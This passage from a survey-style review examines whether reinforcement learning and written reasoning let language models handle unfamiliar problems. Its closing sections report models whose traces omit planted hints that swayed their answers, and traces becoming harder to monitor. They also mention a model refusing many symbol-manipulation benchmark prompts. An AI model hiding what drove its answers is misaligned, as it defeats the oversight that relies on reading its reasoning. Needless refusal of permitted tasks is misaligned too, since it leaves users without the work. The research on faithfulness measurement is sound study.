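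Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR selects among solutions the base model can already produce. Of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In this study, distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model, did extend the range of problems a model could solve, because the traces contained methods the model had not found itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k.

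The evidence for a loss of range is weaker than the paper suggests. After 150 updates, models trained with each of six reinforcement-learning algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4% on MATH500 at k = 256, slightly above the base model's 96.2%. Correct answers on AIME can also come from lucky guesses, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems in a filtered AIME set. They found at least one valid trace for five of six problems that the base model solved (leaving out an unclear case) and for four of six that the trained model solved. Guessing doesn't account for most of the base model's successes, but the sample is tiny.

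In pass@k comparisons, "beyond the base model" has a clear meaning only for a stated number of attempts. A language model usually gives every token some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it could write any solution.

### Combining skills the model already has

On many benchmarks, the base model can already solve most problems within a few hundred attempts, which leaves few that RLVR could newly teach it to solve. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a task that required combining skills in a new way. A model first learned to predict the output of individual string functions, and was then trained with reinforcement learning to apply one function to the result of another.

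The model learned combinations of functions it had not seen, and this carried over to chains of more than two functions and, if the model already knew the elementary skills involved, to a different task. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that pass@k makes RLVR look like mere selection only where the base model already does well.

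*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that partly conflicts with this. Its problems chain together evaluations and inversions of functions in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts produced large gains if supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but no gains if it hadn't, even though the model could do each part separately.

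The two studies may have reached different results because their training problems differed in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues rewarded short combinations, while *Select and Improve* started with chains of three or more parts. Such chains may have given the model almost nothing to learn from, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem about training sets without easy examples. If so, adding two-part chains to the reinforcement learning should have the same effect as adding them to the fine-tuning. The evidence is still limited, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that most work on composition has studied prompting or supervised fine-tuning.

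#### New steps from old ones

The strongest evidence against the pass@k argument comes from a model whose pretraining data are fully known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules. If one rule turns b into dff, the model can also contract dff back to b. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the single symbol it came from.

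A response could have at most 256 tokens. If the model contracts one rule at a time, the easiest problems fit within this limit, but harder ones exceed it by at least one step. Training covered the three easiest of five difficulty levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest level, 18.75% and 6.25% at the next two, and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

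It did so by combining steps into longer ones. For example, where one rule contracts ae to c and another contracts bc to a, the trained model went directly from bae to a. The pretraining data contained no such combined steps. Around training iteration 12,500, combined steps became more common than single ones, and the model increasingly reused combined steps it had found earlier.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the model's successful attempts and trains on them as examples. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an attempt could succeed despite an invalid step, and rejection fine-tuning copied the whole attempt. Their reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose that n of G attempts succeed,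 and that a certain kind of step occurs in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then changes the tendency to use that step in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and an invalid step occurs in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes it less common. Rejection fine-tuning would reinforce the step because it discards the failures. Both methods start from the model's own attempts, so that alone can't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning here.

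This is good evidence that RLVR can produce steps that were absent from pretraining. It doesn't show that RLVR can teach new elementary operations, since every valid shortcut combines rules the model had already learned. The length limit also contributes to the base model's score of zero. With a higher limit, the model might have solved some of the hardest problems one rule at a time.

### What unknown pretraining data leave open

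Abdulsalam and colleagues obtained a similar result by training Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits (combinations of "and", "or" and "not"). After reinforcement learning, the model could find valid short solutions in 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely found them in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of circuit that had never required them in training. But textbooks contain many laws for simplifying such expressions, so Qwen3-4B may have learned some of these shortcuts in pretraining. RLVR could then have made the model use them more often instead of teaching it new ones.

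Invented functions don't fully remove this uncertainty. They keep specific answers out of the pretraining data, but that data still includes ordinary computer code, which constantly applies one function to the result of another. Yuan and colleagues' model may therefore have started with some general ability to combine functions, which reinforcement learning extended to the new ones. In the string-rewriting experiments, the way pretraining had arranged the elementary steps affected which strategies reinforcement learning could develop. The same is probably true of released models, but outsiders can't examine how pretraining arranged the steps in them.

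It is unclear whether Pang and Wang's model enumerated on hard problems because it reverted to a habit from before RLVR or because RLVR encouraged enumeration. In Chu and colleagues' study, "out-of-distribution" means only that the fine-tuning data lacked the new rule. Pretraining almost certainly included card games where a king counts as 13 and many directions that say "turn left", so the results are better evidence about which training method preserves existing abilities than about which one prepares a model for problems that are new to it.

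## Tests of released models on altered and new problems

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still choose the test problems. Some take a familiar problem and change its wording, names or numbers while keeping its logic. Others use problems unlikely to be in any training set, such as puzzles a program has just generated.

Researchers can compare a model's score on altered problems with its score on the originals. If the score falls even though the altered problems are no harder, the model's success on the originals depended on something besides the logic, such as wording it had seen before. But a small change can make a problem harder without anyone noticing, and a score may stay the same only because the training data included similar variants. A high score on newly written problems shows that the model didn't copy finished solutions, but a low score is harder to interpret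 because the problems may simply be difficult.

### Worked examples for stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a procedure. It used Blocksworld, a planning problem in which blocks must be rearranged into given stacks. In the easiest version, all blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the stated order. The examples showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems required stacks of three to 20.

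The table gives accuracy on 261 of these single-stack problems.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each action, for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of a method for single stacks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

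Stechly and colleagues conclude that CoT prompts help only when they are very specific to the problem, but their results only partly support this. The method for any Blocksworld problem kept most of GPT-4's gain, and it did better than the narrower method with Claude 3 Opus. The effect of stack height is stronger evidence for their view. With every prompt, accuracy fell quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples, even though the procedure stays the same.

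They found similar declines when GPT-4-Turbo joined the last letters of words or simplified nested arithmetic expressions. The model did much better at tracking a coin through a series of possible flips, which is the parity problem again. Its accuracy stayed at or above 90% until 31 steps. On coin flips, worked examples with incorrect steps helped almost as much as correct ones (96.8% against 98.9%), so the model can't have learned the procedure from the examples alone.

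The arithmetic expressions used only 118 different elementary calculations, all with single-digit results. Five models got all of these right when asked each one separately, yet GPT-4-Turbo solved only about half of the full expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that accumulating errors aren't the cause, but this doesn't follow, because in a long expression the model must also find the innermost parentheses and copy everything else correctly. Liang and colleagues also found on Atom-Task that steps can fail more often in long chains than in short ones.

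These models are now several generations old, and Blocksworld is less useful for testing newer ones because so much has been published about it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes a Gemini model that seemed to treat the blocks as towers from the start, although the prompt listed them in no particular order. The researchers suspected that the model was using prior knowledge of Blocksworld, but they couldn't confirm this because they had only a summary of its reasoning. They reformulated the problem to hide its origin.

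### School mathematics with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with a clause irrelevant to the answer. They tested 25 models, giving each eight worked examples before every question.

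| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. The tests that changed names and numbers give the weakest support for this. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and o1-mini's rose. The original scores are also uncertain because they come from only 100 questions. A score of 87% has a standard error of about three percentage points, but the significance test treated the original score as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops in score are not significant under the assumptions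 of critics who account for this uncertainty.

They reply that a model which understands a question should get every version of it right, so any variation counts against it. That standard is reasonable when only the names change, and the models don't meet it. But variation between versions doesn't show that the models had memorized the originals, because a model that had never seen GSM8K could also be sensitive to wording.

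Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the open models with a method that lets each template have its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and adjusting for this removed half of the remaining significant effects. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats that Długosz and colleagues tried. With only 100 templates, the test could easily miss a small real effect, so these results don't show that the other 12 models were unaffected.

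The extra clauses had a larger effect, but they make the problems harder as well as less familiar. Arithmetic errors are probably a minor cause of the wrong answers. On questions with two extra clauses, Gemma2-9b-it got 97.1% of its written calculations right. At that rate, about 84% of six-calculation solutions would contain no arithmetic error, yet the model solved only 41.8% of the questions. After fine-tuning on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, Phi-3.5 did slightly better on such questions but worse on those with two.

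#### Clauses that don't matter

Adding irrelevant clauses to questions lowered every model's score, and Długosz and colleagues' reanalysis doesn't cover these altered questions. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some models still made such errors when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause.

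School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need. A model that has learned to use every number will do well in training and fail on this test, much as DataAlchemy's models followed simple rules that fitted their training data. The test is good evidence that models do this, but some questions are ambiguous. In one, the problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader could assume that it matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't give human scores, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in accuracy comes from such wording.

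#### Altered problems in 2026

More recent tests show large differences between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with public weights did much worse, and some, including Qwen3, scored 0% on certain tasks with distorted text or visual encodings. Substitutions that changed the content but left the text readable had little effect on any model's accuracy, so part of the difficulty may be decoding the question before reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score doesn't show whether it could have solved them.

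Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't always help with altered problems. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a test of school mathematics in Bangla, altered questions lowered scores by 20 to 40 percentage points under standard prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed this gap and raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by about 24 points on average, but it lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-OSS-120B already reasons before it answers, so the instruction may have added nothing useful.

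### Puzzles of increasing size

Researchers can make puzzles harder without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by a team that included Mirzadeh, used four: Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, a version of Blocksworld, and River Crossing, in which groups cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The team compared models that write long chains of thought with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

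On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, long reasoning gave a growing advantage. On large ones, both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy, although the reasoning models did so at larger sizes. The researchers took this as a sign of fundamental limits.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the tests didn't separate reasoning from the ability to write out very long answers. Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the answer for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens. The comment also points out that some puzzles in the test had no solution, so a score of zero on them isn't evidence about the models' abilities. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, six pairs can't cross under the usual rules in a boat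 that holds three people.

The comment also objects that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. A simple rule determines each of the many moves in Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing needs far fewer moves but requires the solver to search for them and check that each is safe. The comment therefore recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that generates all the moves for any number of disks.

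A model with a tool that runs code could write such a program instead of carrying out the moves itself. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* reports that tools make collapses of this kind less severe. This matters for what a complete system can do, but it doesn't show whether the model can carry out a long series of steps in text, which was the original question. Programs for Tower of Hanoi are also in many textbooks, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning about a new problem.

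These objections undermine the conclusion about fundamental limits and explain some of the zero scores. They don't affect the results on small and medium puzzles, where the answers were short enough and solutions existed, and they don't explain every failure on larger ones. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models other than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro still failed at River Crossing from levels 2 to 6, because they identified unsafe crossings inconsistently. On the Rubik's Cube, every model solved the first three levels, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the sixth. If the point of failure depends this much on the model and the puzzle, a single limit on written reasoning probably doesn't explain it.

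Puzzle results also go out of date quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 on 200 difficult Sudokus, 200 puzzles of a variant called Snowflake, and 200 mazes in April 2026. None of the models solved any. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, using only a few thousand tokens per puzzle. The comparison isn't exact, because the April puzzles came from an earlier version of the generator. The difficult Sudokus were still much harder for the newer models than Snowflake.

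### Harder, combined and unconventional mathematics

A larger puzzle tests only one kind of shift. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built mathematics problems from 40 templates to test three kinds separately:

| Shift | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (more complexity) | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a dodecagon |
| Compositional (skills combined) | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
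| Transformative (a new approach) | Count the five-letter words that use at most 3 c's, 2 a's and 2 t's | Count the n-letter words that use at most n − 1 each of a, b and c |

Going through the cases works for the five-letter words but becomes unmanageable for large n. It is easier to start from all 3^n possible words and remove the three that repeat a single letter n times, which gives 3^n − 3.

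Sun and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on problems of increasing complexity. Accuracy fell from near 100% to almost zero. The solutions were short enough for the models to write out, so the main objection to the puzzle study doesn't apply. One problem, about distributing letters among containers, required tracking only 36 states at the sixth level of complexity, but the models failed even with dozens of attempts.

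The traces suggest that one reason is a shift from calculation to guessing. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers for the rank of a matrix, calculation made up about 65% of the trace at the easiest level but less than 40% at the seventh. Guesses about the answer took up more of the trace, while the remaining calculations became more accurate. Pang and Wang's model also turned from working out the answer to guessing it when problems got harder. Sun and colleagues used o4-mini to classify the parts of each trace, so the exact shares are less certain than the trend.

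The training data of these four models are secret, so more complex problems aren't necessarily further from what the models were trained on. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, so they knew how the test problems differed from those training problems.

On logic puzzles, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 points on harder problems. On greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% after training on the four easier levels. Because accuracy started so low, successful attempts may have been too rare for training to build on.

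Training on separate skills did little to improve accuracy on problems that combined them. In one setting, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose by almost 70 points from 13%, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by about 6 points or less. Yuan and colleagues' model likewise learned to combine functions only after training on some combinations. Sun and colleagues deliberately left combinations out of training, so their results show that mastering skills separately isn't enough, but don't rule out that training could teach a model to combine them.

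On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On one type of matrix problem, accuracy fell from 70% to 40%, although the model got much better at the familiar type. Here, training on the standard method seems to have displaced a better method the model already had.

### Unfamiliar games and missing state

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to use trial and error to learn what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

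The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older text instead of deleting it (compaction), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, responded that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

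ARC Prize has since published results for both setups. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
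|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same model, so the difference must come from the state or how it is presented to the model. A low score in the standard harness is therefore poor evidence that a model can't handle unfamiliar games.

But the gap doesn't show which information was missing, because the adapter both keeps hidden reasoning and changes how the rest of the conversation is handled. Hidden reasoning may not be the more important of the two. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting really turns hidden reasoning off, the gain must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. Without hidden reasoning, a model may also do more of its work in visible notes, which could explain why scores in the standard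 harness were higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning.

It is also unclear whether the standard harness withholds necessary information. According to ARC Prize, it provides everything required to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. On this view, part of the gap measures how well Astra chooses what to write down. Another part may reflect a distribution shift, since OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, which does little to teach them to work without it.

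Comparisons of models over time should use the same harness for each model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it run code. Astra wrote its own planners and search programs, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and it makes sense to read tool-assisted solutions to the earlier puzzles the same way.

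### New problems and distance from training

*Darmok* (2026) describes a test on a problem that was certainly new. On the day of a cryptic crossword championship, GPT-6 Astra returned all 30 answers to the final in 5 minutes and 38 seconds, while the human winner took 10 minutes and 5 seconds. Across seven championship puzzles with three attempts each, Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5 made no mistakes in any response they completed. A token limit cut off some responses, and raising it for the three hardest puzzles fixed this.

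Such results count against the claim that models fail whenever they can't copy a solution. But a new crossword isn't necessarily far from the training data. Cryptic clues follow conventions that setters have used in published puzzles for decades, so a model may have learned every operation involved, such as recognizing an anagram signal, and only have to combine them in a new way. The same may be true of ARC-AGI-3. Its games are unfamiliar, but they have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says that they don't capture the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence.

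Models also still fail on new problems. On a subset of 108 abstract reasoning tasks in *A2RBench* (2026), GPT-5 scored 38%, and the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse. The researchers attributed the difference to the amount of reasoning and the choice of strategy, because GPT-5 used the most tokens. A newer and generally more capable model is therefore not necessarily better at a particular kind of new problem.

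To test whether written reasoning fails outside the training distribution, researchers would have to estimate how far a problem is from the training data before they see the model's score. Otherwise, anyone who believes that it fails there could explain every success by saying that the problem must have been close to the training data. This may well be true of crosswords, but if the model's success is the only evidence of closeness, no result could count against their belief. A developer could estimate the distance by searching its training data for similar problems, including any games it had generated for reinforcement learning, and publish what it found before running the test.

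## What the written steps reveal under shift

When a problem is new, users often have no solution to check the model's answer against, so they can judge it only by its trace. A faithful trace shows what the answer depended on, while a valid trace supports the answer even if the model found it another way. A correct answer does not guarantee that its trace is faithful or valid, as in DataAlchemy, where some correct answers came with wrong traces.

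Researchers use several tests, which measure different things:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Whether the answer depends on the missing steps | Influences that the trace never mentions |
| Put a mistake into a step | Whether the answer follows the written text | The difference between ignoring a mistake and repairing it |
| Plant a hint in the question | Whether the trace mentions a known influence | Influences that nobody planted |
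| Check every step with a program | Whether the steps are right | Whether the model used them |

### Cutting and corrupting steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the list of answers, which shows that its answer here depended on the written steps.

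The trace changed the answer the model would give without one more than 60% of the time on the algebra test, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with rows of dots, which gave the model as many tokens but no content. Accuracy didn't improve over direct answering, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of the steps. Rewording the trace made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording didn't carry useful hidden information.

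An unchanged answer shows that the model can reach it without the steps. The steps may still have played a part the first time, because a model may have more than one way to reach the same answer. A changed answer shows that the text matters, but other factors may also affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace necessary if changing it changes the answer, and points out that a necessary trace can still omit important information from the prompt. Lanham and colleagues had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so their tests can rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but can't certify a trace as faithful.

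### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) put biases into prompts to see whether models' traces would omit them, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes two of these biases. In one, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). In the other, the user suggested an answer and asked for the model's opinion. According to Lanham and colleagues, when the examples were biased, the models' answers followed the bias, but their traces gave other reasons and didn't mention it. This rules out the simplest account, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace, as the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, but it doesn't show that the trace had no effect.

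*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that write long traces before answering. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made models use such hints more, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

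Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 exam questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. In these 10,276 cases, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 now reached 74.8% instead of 39%. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition clearly matters, because two ways of classifying the same traces gave very different results:

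| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword check accepts any trace that mentions the expert. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the expert's view, so a trace that mentions the expert but argues on other grounds could pass the keyword check and fail Claude's. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) also notes that measured faithfulness can be much higher under other criteria, and calls it too strong to reject written reasoning altogether based on these tests.

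By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Asking the model afterwards is also no substitute for reading the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into traces. The text reliably changed the answers, but the models seldom mentioned it when they explained themselves.

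Planted hints are a useful analogy for one danger under distribution shift. A new problem may resemble a famous one, and the resemblance can influence the answer just as a hint does. The model might write a derivation that doesn't mention the famous problem. But hint tests can't detect this, because nobody knows which resemblance to look for. Young's questions also came from two well-known collections, and the study didn't compare questions inside and outside the models' training data.

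### When the model needs the steps

The usual reply to these results is that a trace is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without it. A model can recall the answer to an easy question and then add a justification. But a model that can't multiply two long numbers internally must write down intermediate results that a reader can see. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It compares the trace to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and asks whether the trace contains enough information for monitoring instead of whether it contains everything.

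Lanham and colleagues had already found that, on seven of eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing steps more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models of the same size relied more on the steps when there were more numbers to add.

Emmons and colleagues tested the argument with simple hints, which state the answer, and complex hints, which take work to use. A complex hint might state that the answer is option (H + K) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. H is then 7 and K is 10, and their sum, 17, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the hint points to B. Their Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely followed complex ones, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found the same pattern in 11 models from six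 families.

Dhoot acknowledges that part of this result may come from models ignoring hints that take too much work to decode, which wouldn't show that they reason openly when they have to. In a further experiment, models usually mentioned the hint even when they could have decoded it without writing anything, so their openness was partly a habit that different training could remove.

#### Errors that carry through

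Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the argument on questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, had answered correctly. For each question, they altered one step of the model's trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue from there.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
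| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu also used different kinds of alteration, changing numbers or operators in GSM8K and inserting false claims elsewhere, so they tested the missing combinations. False claims in GSM8K traces led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so in 64.5%. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of alteration.

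When Gemma's answer stayed correct, it was often impossible to tell why. A language model judge sorted these cases by whether Gemma ignored the error or openly corrected it. The share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. Only the share of wrong answers did not depend on those instructions.

That share is also an imperfect measure of how much a model uses its trace. Suppose a model reads 7 × 6 = 48 in its trace, corrects the product to 42 and continues. It has used the step, but its test result is the same as if it had ignored it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Jia and Mu included as a reasoning-trained model, passed on fewer errors overall, and its error rate differed less between easy and hard tasks.

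#### Difficulty and distribution shift

None of this evidence is directly about distribution shift. A familiar task, such as adding 16 numbers, can be hard to do without written steps, and an unfamiliar question can have a short answer that needs none. If the argument holds, though, correct answers should depend more on the trace when a shift makes problems harder.

The written steps reveal much less when the model fails. A correct answer to a hard problem requires computation, but a wrong answer may be a guess that required no steps. DeepSeek-R1's failed traces contained more guessing on Sun and colleagues' harder problems, so a long trace can contain little of the work that the problem needs. It also isn't always an advantage for the answer to depend on the trace, because Gemma carried mistakes from the trace into its answer most often on hard tasks, where readers are probably least able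 to spot them.

Future models may also not need to write down as many of their steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* (September 2026) reported reduced monitorability for the model.

### Traces that a program can check

Prose is hard to check automatically, so in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used traces with an exact meaning. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through 30 × 30 mazes. The training traces came from A*, the search method that Neuhaus and colleagues also used. Each line records that a cell was opened for exploration or closed, and gives the distance travelled to reach it and an estimate of the distance remaining. A program can replay these lines, reject the trace at the first illegal operation, and check that the search leads to the path in the answer.

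One model was trained on 500,000 tree mazes, which have no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Another was trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. The tests used both kinds, along with tree mazes from two other generators and cave-like mazes.

On the familiar kind of maze, 79.9% of the tree-maze model's paths were correct, and 97.7% of those followed a valid trace. On tree mazes with long corridors, the figures fell to 54.0% and 92.0%. The model solved none of the caves or random-wall mazes.

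In a separate test, a model found fewer correct paths when problems needed longer searches than those in its training data, and the correct paths it did find were less likely to have valid traces. After training on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, it found 67.8% of paths at lengths in that range, and 87.9% of those had valid traces. On problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found 16.2% of paths, and 51.8% of those had valid traces.

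#### What a valid trace implies

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity doesn't reliably predict whether the answer is correct. But most of their figures give the share of correct answers that had valid traces, while a reader needs to know how often an answer is correct given a valid trace. Combining the accuracy figures with the published counts of errors, pooled over all five kinds of test maze, gives approximate values for this:

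| Model | Correct if the trace passes | Correct if the trace fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tree mazes | 98% | 3% |
| Tree mazes, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 3% |
| Random walls | 97% | 10% |
| Random walls, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 53% |

By this measure, validity was an excellent predictor before reinforcement learning. Pooling makes the contrast larger for the tree-maze model because the pooled data include two kinds of maze on which the model always failed. Passing the validity check is strong evidence almost by definition, because the program also checks that the answer's path is the one the search found.

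In the last row, the important exception, reinforcement learning rewarded correct paths whether or not their traces were valid. The random-wall model became much more accurate, but on the kind of maze it was trained on, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. After such training, an invalid trace is no longer much reason to reject an answer, though a valid one is still good evidence that the answer is correct.

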